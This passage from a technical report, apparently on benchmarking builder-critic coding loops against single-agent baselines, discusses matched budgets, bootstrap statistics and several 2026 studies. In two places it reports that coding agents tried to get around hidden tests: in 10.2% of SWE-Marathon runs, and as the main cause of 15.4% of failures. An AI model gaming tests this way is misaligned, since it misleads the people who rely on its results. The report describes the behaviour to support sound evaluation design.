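A loop can beat a single agent for reasons unrelated to the critic. It usually runs longer and uses more tokens, and it often starts from a better plan. To find out what the critic adds, a team has to compare the loop with single-agent setups that share some of these advantages.

### What to keep the same

The loop and the single-model run need the same model, request and starting files. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) also recommends holding the prompt, tools, memory and harness constant, and declaring each side's budget in advance. Without a declared budget, a team can stop its loop at whichever round looks best.

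Hidden tests should score the final software, and the harness has to prevent every agent from seeing them or their results during the run. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 combinations of model and harness on 20 large projects. In 10.2% of the 1,300 runs, the delivered software contained an attempt to get around the tests. The rate was 26.0% for GPT-5.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. The benchmark's defences caught every attempt the researchers identified, but with weaker defences a comparison could measure how readily each system cheats.

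Each system also needs several runs per task, because a single run can mislead, as it did when Autonomic first measured the saving from carrying less context. Desai and colleagues ran every task five times and warn that one or two runs aren't enough to tell similar systems apart on projects this long.

Repeated runs of the same task are not independent evidence. Suppose an agent always passes 6 of 20 tasks and always fails the other 14. Running each task five times gives a pass rate of 30%, with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points if all 100 runs are treated as independent. But there are only 20 independent results, so the standard error should be 10.2 points.

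Peng and colleagues recommend a bootstrap over whole tasks, which avoids this mistake. It draws tasks at random, allowing repeats, and keeps every run by both systems on a task together. It then recalculates the difference between the systems, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives a range for the true difference.

### Four rivals to the loop

Each rival tests a different explanation for the loop's success. If the loop still wins, the team can rule that explanation out:

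| Rival | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | The builder would have done as well without help |
| One agent told to check its work | The instruction to check helped, and a separate critic was unnecessary |
| One agent with the loop's whole budget | Extra tokens or time helped, however the agents used them |
| Several independent attempts, with the best one chosen | Extra chances to succeed helped, and the criticism did not |

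The **single-agent baseline** is one agent working alone. Many published comparisons use no other baseline, so they show how much the whole system gains but not why.

**One agent told to check its work** can do surprisingly well. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared a Codex agent working alone with one that could delegate to helper agents. In one task, the agent had to rebuild a database tool called atlas and could run the original program to see how it behaved. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped with 47% of the hidden tests passing when it worked alone and 77% when it had helpers. Another single agent, briefly instructed to try out the original's whole interface first and check every recorded behaviour before finishing, reached 75% at a fraction of the helpers' cost. The helpers were not critics, but a simple instruction could also produce the gain seen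 from adding a critic.

**A single agent given the loop's whole budget** needs prompting to keep working, because agents usually stop when they judge the task finished. In some runs, each time the agent stopped, Lyu and colleagues told it how much time remained and asked it to compare its program with the original on new inputs. Using more tokens may achieve little by itself. When Desai and colleagues ranked the runs on each task by token use, the fifth that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%. Runs that hit problems tend to last longer, so this doesn't show that extra tokens cause failures.

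**Several independent attempts** give the model more chances to succeed. If each attempt has a 60% chance of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%. But the team can deliver only one program, so it needs a way to choose, such as visible tests or a rubric. Choosing with the hidden tests would make this method look far better than it is. Because a selector is a kind of critic, this comparison tests whether sending faults back for repair works better than picking among finished programs.

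The budget can be split into fewer, longer attempts or more, shorter ones. *WybeCoder* (2026), a study of agents that write programs with machine-checked proofs, found that the best split depends on the total budget and possibly on how the model was trained, so a fair test should try more than one split.

If the loop includes a planner, the team should also run the planner and builder without the critic. A harness with parts that can be switched off makes this easier. *ExecuGraph* (Deekshith, Prabha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can run as a single attempt, as one agent that retries after seeing its error messages, or as a full team with a planner and reviewer. With small models on 30 algorithm problems, the three versions did not differ significantly. The test was too small to rule out a useful gain, but the design separates the effect of running the code from the effect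 of adding agents.

### Could a gain of 3.6 points be chance?

Adversarial Review, the loop with an auditor described earlier, solved 75.2% of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, and the builder alone solved 71.6%. That is 376 issues against 358. If the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.752 × 0.248 ÷ 500 + 0.716 × 0.284 ÷ 500) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

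The gain of 3.6 points is about 1.3 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear in about one experiment in five. The 95% range for the true difference runs from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 9.1.

But both methods attempted the same issues, and an issue that is easy for one is usually easy for the other. The issues that both solved or both failed say nothing about which method is better. Let b be the number that only Adversarial Review solved and c the number that only the builder alone solved. The difference in standard errors is then approximately:

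z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

The totals show that b − c is 18, but they don't give b or c. The answer depends on how many issues changed hands:

| Only Adversarial Review solved | Only the builder alone solved | z |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 18 | 2.4 |
| 51 | 33 | 2.0 |
| 59 | 41 | 1.8 |
| 107 | 89 | 1.3 |

The last row is roughly what independence would imply, which is probably too pessimistic. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to write test files, its result changed on only 54 of the same 500 issues. Adversarial Review's gain would be significant with 54 changes but not with 100. Only the task-by-task results can show whether it is significant. Even a significant gain would be due to the whole method, including its planning phase.

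### Harness-of-Harness: the loop around three coding agents

In September 2026, Yan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-of-Harness*, tested a loop built on top of existing coding agents. The same model and harness play a planner, a builder and a critic in separate sessions. Each loop has four steps:

1. The planner reads the specification and the critic's last report. It chooses at most three priorities and lists working features that the builder must preserve.
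2. The builder edits the software and tests each change as it goes.
3. The critic runs and inspects a read-only copy. It counts a requirement as met only if a record, such as a log or a screenshot, supports it.
4. The critic's report goes to the planner for the next loop.

The harness runs a fixed number of loops, three in the main experiment, even if the critic approves the work earlier. The agents never see the benchmark scores.

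The experiment used three benchmarks:

- **GameCraft-Bench** asks for playable games in Godot, a game engine. Yan and colleagues used 45 of its 140 tasks. Scores run from 0 to 100, with content depth and artistic presentation worth 35% each, and game mechanics and visual clarity worth 15% each. A game that does not run scores zero.
- **FrontierSWE** sets long engineering and research tasks, such as rewriting Git in another programming language. They used 15 of its 17 tasks, each with its own scoring rule.
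- **ProgramBench** gives the agent a program's documentation and a runnable copy, and asks it to rebuild the program. The score is the average share of hidden tests passed.

The plain harness made one ordinary development pass at each task. The table compares it with the software after one and three loops:

| Harness and model | Benchmark | Plain harness | One loop | Three loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
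| Codex, GPT-5.5 | GameCraft-Bench | 49.6 | 59.7 | 71.5 |
| | FrontierSWE | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| | ProgramBench | 60.4% | 65.4% | 66.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GameCraft-Bench | 26.9 | 28.6 | 49.0 |
| | FrontierSWE | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| | ProgramBench | 45.3% | 55.3% | 57.6% |
| Pi, MiniMax-M3 | GameCraft-Bench | 42.2 | 49.1 | 58.8 |
| | FrontierSWE | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| | ProgramBench | 35.8% | 48.7% | 52.7% |

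Three loops beat the plain harness in all nine comparisons. The critic cannot have caused the gain from the first loop, because it first reports after the builder has finished that version. That gain must come from the planner, the builder's instructions to test as it goes, or chance. The critic's reports could affect only the second and third loops, which produced more than half of the gain on GameCraft-Bench. On ProgramBench, the first loop alone produced 76% to 82% of the total gain.

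The FrontierSWE averages also depend on a few tasks. With GPT-5.5, four of the 15 tasks account for about 90% of the gain. The plain harness scored zero on two of those four. Yan and colleagues ran each task once per condition, so an unlucky run by the plain harness could have contributed a lot to the gain.

Yan and colleagues report an average relative gain of 52% and a maximum of 83%. For FrontierSWE, they calculate the gain from the share of pairwise comparisons that a system wins against the other systems and earlier versions. The 83% is a rise in that share from 35% to 64%, so it doesn't mean the software became 83% better.

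### Was the budget equal?

The main comparison let the loops use more tokens than the plain harness. On GameCraft-Bench with GPT-5.5, three loops used 8.41 million tokens per game, 3.2 times as many as the plain harness. On FrontierSWE, the token counts appear to cover each loop separately, because the third loop's count is lower than the first's with all three models. Those counts add up to between 2.4 and 5.2 times the plain harness's total, depending on the model.

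Yan and colleagues therefore ran a closer comparison on the 45 games with GPT-5.5. After each pass, they told the plain agent, "Continue developing and testing the current game":

| Method | Development passes | Score | Tokens per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 1 | 49.6 | 2.59 million |
| Plain agent, continued | 2 | 55.0 | 4.56 million |
| Plain agent, continued | 3 | 58.2 | 6.33 million |
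| Loop | 1 | 59.7 | 2.88 million |
| Loop | 2 | 64.8 | 5.67 million |
| Loop | 3 | 71.5 | 8.41 million |

Two loops scored 6.6 points more than three ordinary passes and used 10% fewer tokens. This is good evidence that the loop's advantage on these games does not come only from using more tokens. The difference in cost may not match the difference in tokens, because the token counts include cached input.

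Yan and colleagues gave the agent a vague instruction to continue, though, and didn't ask it to compare the game with the specification or look for missing features. A single agent might have done better with careful instructions for checking its work, but they did not test this. They also did not test choosing the best of several independently built games.

A separate experiment on GameCraft-Bench tested the effect of the critic's reports by running the critic but withholding its findings from the planner. The system scored 65.2 after three loops, about 6 points below the full system's 71.5. It still scored 7 points more than the plain agent did after three passes, although it also used more tokens. Planning and dividing the work into small steps seem to matter about as much as the criticism.

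The full system scored higher than both the version without feedback and the continued plain agent on all 45 games. Chance alone would almost never produce such consistent results, even with a single run per game. But agents' results usually vary enough from run to run that a win on every game is surprising, so it would be useful for another team to repeat the experiment.

Two other changes lowered the score. Keeping the first plan for all three loops reduced it to 63.4. Rebuilding the game from scratch in each loop reduced it to 63.7 and increased token use to 11.12 million.

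In a longer run without a comparison, the system built a first-person shooter with GPT-5.6 Sol. After 70 loops, it had closed 65 of the 81 faults it had recorded. It had also reopened 17 faults because later changes broke features that the critic had already verified.

### Single agents on whole projects

A critic can improve the result only if the single agent leaves faults that the critic could find. Two benchmarks of whole projects suggest that agents often do.

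Desai and colleagues set tasks such as porting Kubernetes, a system for managing servers, to Rust, or building a working copy of Slack. They published the results in June 2026. The agents had between 2 and 10 hours per task, and no combination of model and harness passed more than 30% of its runs. GPT-5.5 read the logs of 526 failed runs and classified the main cause:

| Main cause of failure | Share of failures |
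|---|---|
| The code did not work | 41.6% |
| The agent ran out of time | 31.4% |
| The agent tried to get around the tests | 15.4% |
| The agent stopped too early | 7.6% |
| The agent checked its work poorly | 4.0% |

Although poor checking was seldom the main cause, GPT-5.5 flagged some sign of it in 99.6% of the failures. Desai and colleagues conclude that better local tests could plausibly have exposed the faults before the agents submitted their work. This supports using a critic, but less strongly than the figure suggests, because the analysis covered only failed runs and successful agents may also have checked poorly. For agents that were already running out of time, a critic would have made the problem worse.

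Newer models come much closer to complete success on smaller projects. In *Zero2Repo*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 17 libraries and tools from written requirements. A project counted as solved only if it passed every hidden test. GPT-6 Astra in Codex solved 15, and Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode solved 14.

Of the 306 runs, 172 failed. In 95 of these, the software passed at least 90% of the hidden tests, and one program passed 387 of 388. These near misses are good cases for a critic, because most of the program already worked and the written requirements described the missing behaviour. But 51 runs never got a complete test result, mostly because the agent ran out of time or did not submit anything. For those, a time limit on building and a reminder to submit would probably help more than a review.

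Long projects also give early mistakes time to spread. Peng and colleagues cite the ChainSWE experiment, in which agents fixed a series of bugs in the same project. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each one started from correct code, but 36.5% when they built on their own earlier changes. A critic that caught faults between steps might recover some of that difference, but to recover all of it, the critic would have to catch every fault and the builder would have to repair each one properly.

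### How much the harness changes the result

A team that compares its own loop with another company's coding agent is also comparing two harnesses. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the same model often solved a different number of projects in a different harness:

| Model | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | – | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 11 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | – | 10 | 9 |
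| GPT-6 Sol | 9 | – | 6 |

A difference of three projects out of 17 is 18 percentage points, which is larger than most of the gains from critics in this report. But each entry comes from one run per project. GPT-6 Astra solved four projects only in Codex and one only in OpenCode, and an exact test on those five gives a p-value of 0.375. The harness may matter a lot, but these results don't prove that it does for any one model.

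Token use varies even more. In the experiments by Desai and colleagues, GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.40 million tokens per run in Terminus 2, an open-source harness, and 4.8 million in Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 used 4.4 million in Terminus 2 and 21.9 million in Claude Code. A loop that uses five times as many tokens as a single agent may do so only because it runs in a different harness. The single agent should therefore run in the same harness as the loop's builder.

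### Other comparisons at equal budgets

Other experiments with matched budgets have found smaller gains than Harness-of-Harness did, though most of them tested teams of agents rather than a critic alone. *CodeTeam* (Wang et al., 2026) generated whole code projects with several agents that planned and verified the work. This system passed 48.25% of the counted tests, compared with 45.80% for a single agent using almost the same amount of computing. Neither system completed any of the projects.

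Lyu and colleagues drew 30 tasks at random from ProgramBench and 30 from NL2Repo, a benchmark in which agents write Python libraries from a specification. In November 2026 they reported that helpers raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 points and multiplied the cost by 2.6 to 3.8. At equal cost, a single agent scored as well as or better than an agent with helpers.

The helpers were more useful on hard tasks. On three of these, Lyu and colleagues kept both systems working for up to 20 hours of agent time. At equal cost, the team overtook the single agent late in the run, unless the team's code broke. These long runs cost about $500 each for the GPT-5.6 Sol team, compared with less than $20 for a run that stopped by itself.

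Part of the team's advantage came from fresh contexts. In very long sessions, the single agent kept making small edits to the same code with little improvement. A series of single agents that each started with an empty conversation made faster early progress on all three tasks. Many builder-critic loops also restart the builder in every round, so a comparison should include a single builder that restarts just as often but receives no criticism, to separate the effect of the critic from the effect of restarting.

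*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest matched study. It covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure across six benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Each combination had the same prompts, tools and computing budget. Relative to a single agent's score, team performance ranged from 80.8% higher to 70.0% lower.

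The largest gain was in financial analysis, where agents could work on separate parts under a coordinator. The largest loss was in a planning game where every step depended on earlier ones, and every team structure did worse than a single agent. Neither task was software development. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, described the same pattern in an earlier version with 180 combinations. Software projects contain both kinds of work. Agents can write separate modules at the same time, but tracing one bug through a program usually requires one line of investigation.

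Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent's accuracy exceeded about 45%. TeamBench's results by task difficulty show a similar pattern. But the 45% figure is not a reliable cut-off for critics, because most of the teams Kim and colleagues studied divided up the task itself. Tao and colleagues' tests still helped GPT-5.6-sol, which solved more than 80% of SWE-bench Verified alone, although their comparison did not hold the budget equal. The statistical model behind the 45% figure also explains only 37% of the variation in performance.

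The study has a more encouraging result for critics. Errors multiplied by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently and nobody checked their outputs, but by a factor of 4.4 when a coordinator checked the work before combining it. The coordinator also assigned the work, so the checking may not account for the whole difference.

The choice of model can reverse the result. *WybeCoder* compared one agent working step by step with a team that divided each proof into smaller goals. The team did better with Gemini 3, while the single agent did better with Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

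### The gain from a newer model

A team that wants better software can also switch to a newer model. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) gives these scores for single agents:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 82.6% | 96.2% | 96.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 58.6% | 64.6% | 79.2% |
| NL2Repo | 45.1% | 56.8% | 75.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 73.8% | 88.8% | 89.1% |

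Moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol added 13.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. Adversarial Review added 3.6 points on the same benchmark, and Zhang and colleagues' cheap critic added 3.9 to 6.6. The critics worked with other builders, so these gains are not directly comparable, but the gain from the newer model was two to four times as large as the gains from the critics.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, however. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2% here, almost 15 points above the 81.5% that Tao and colleagues measured for it without a critic. The harness and settings probably explain much of that gap, which is larger than the gain from the newer model. A team should therefore run both models in its own harness before deciding.

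A critic can also add little to a leading model's score on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 96.2%, failing only 19 of the 500 issues. To add 3.6 points, the loop would have to fix 18 of those 19 without breaking any of the 481 correct patches. Testing a critic with such a model requires harder tasks, such as those in NL2Repo or SWE-bench Pro.

A newer model can also cost less. In tests by Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 2 of the 17 projects for $75.38, and adding a critic would have increased that cost. The newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 7 in the same harness for $3.36.

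Newer models may also do more of the checking themselves. When Lyu and colleagues gave the atlas task to GPT-6.1 Sol without helpers, it worked for longer before stopping and passed 88% of the hidden tests, 11 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol with helpers. Adding helpers to GPT-6.1 Sol raised its score by only 2 points.
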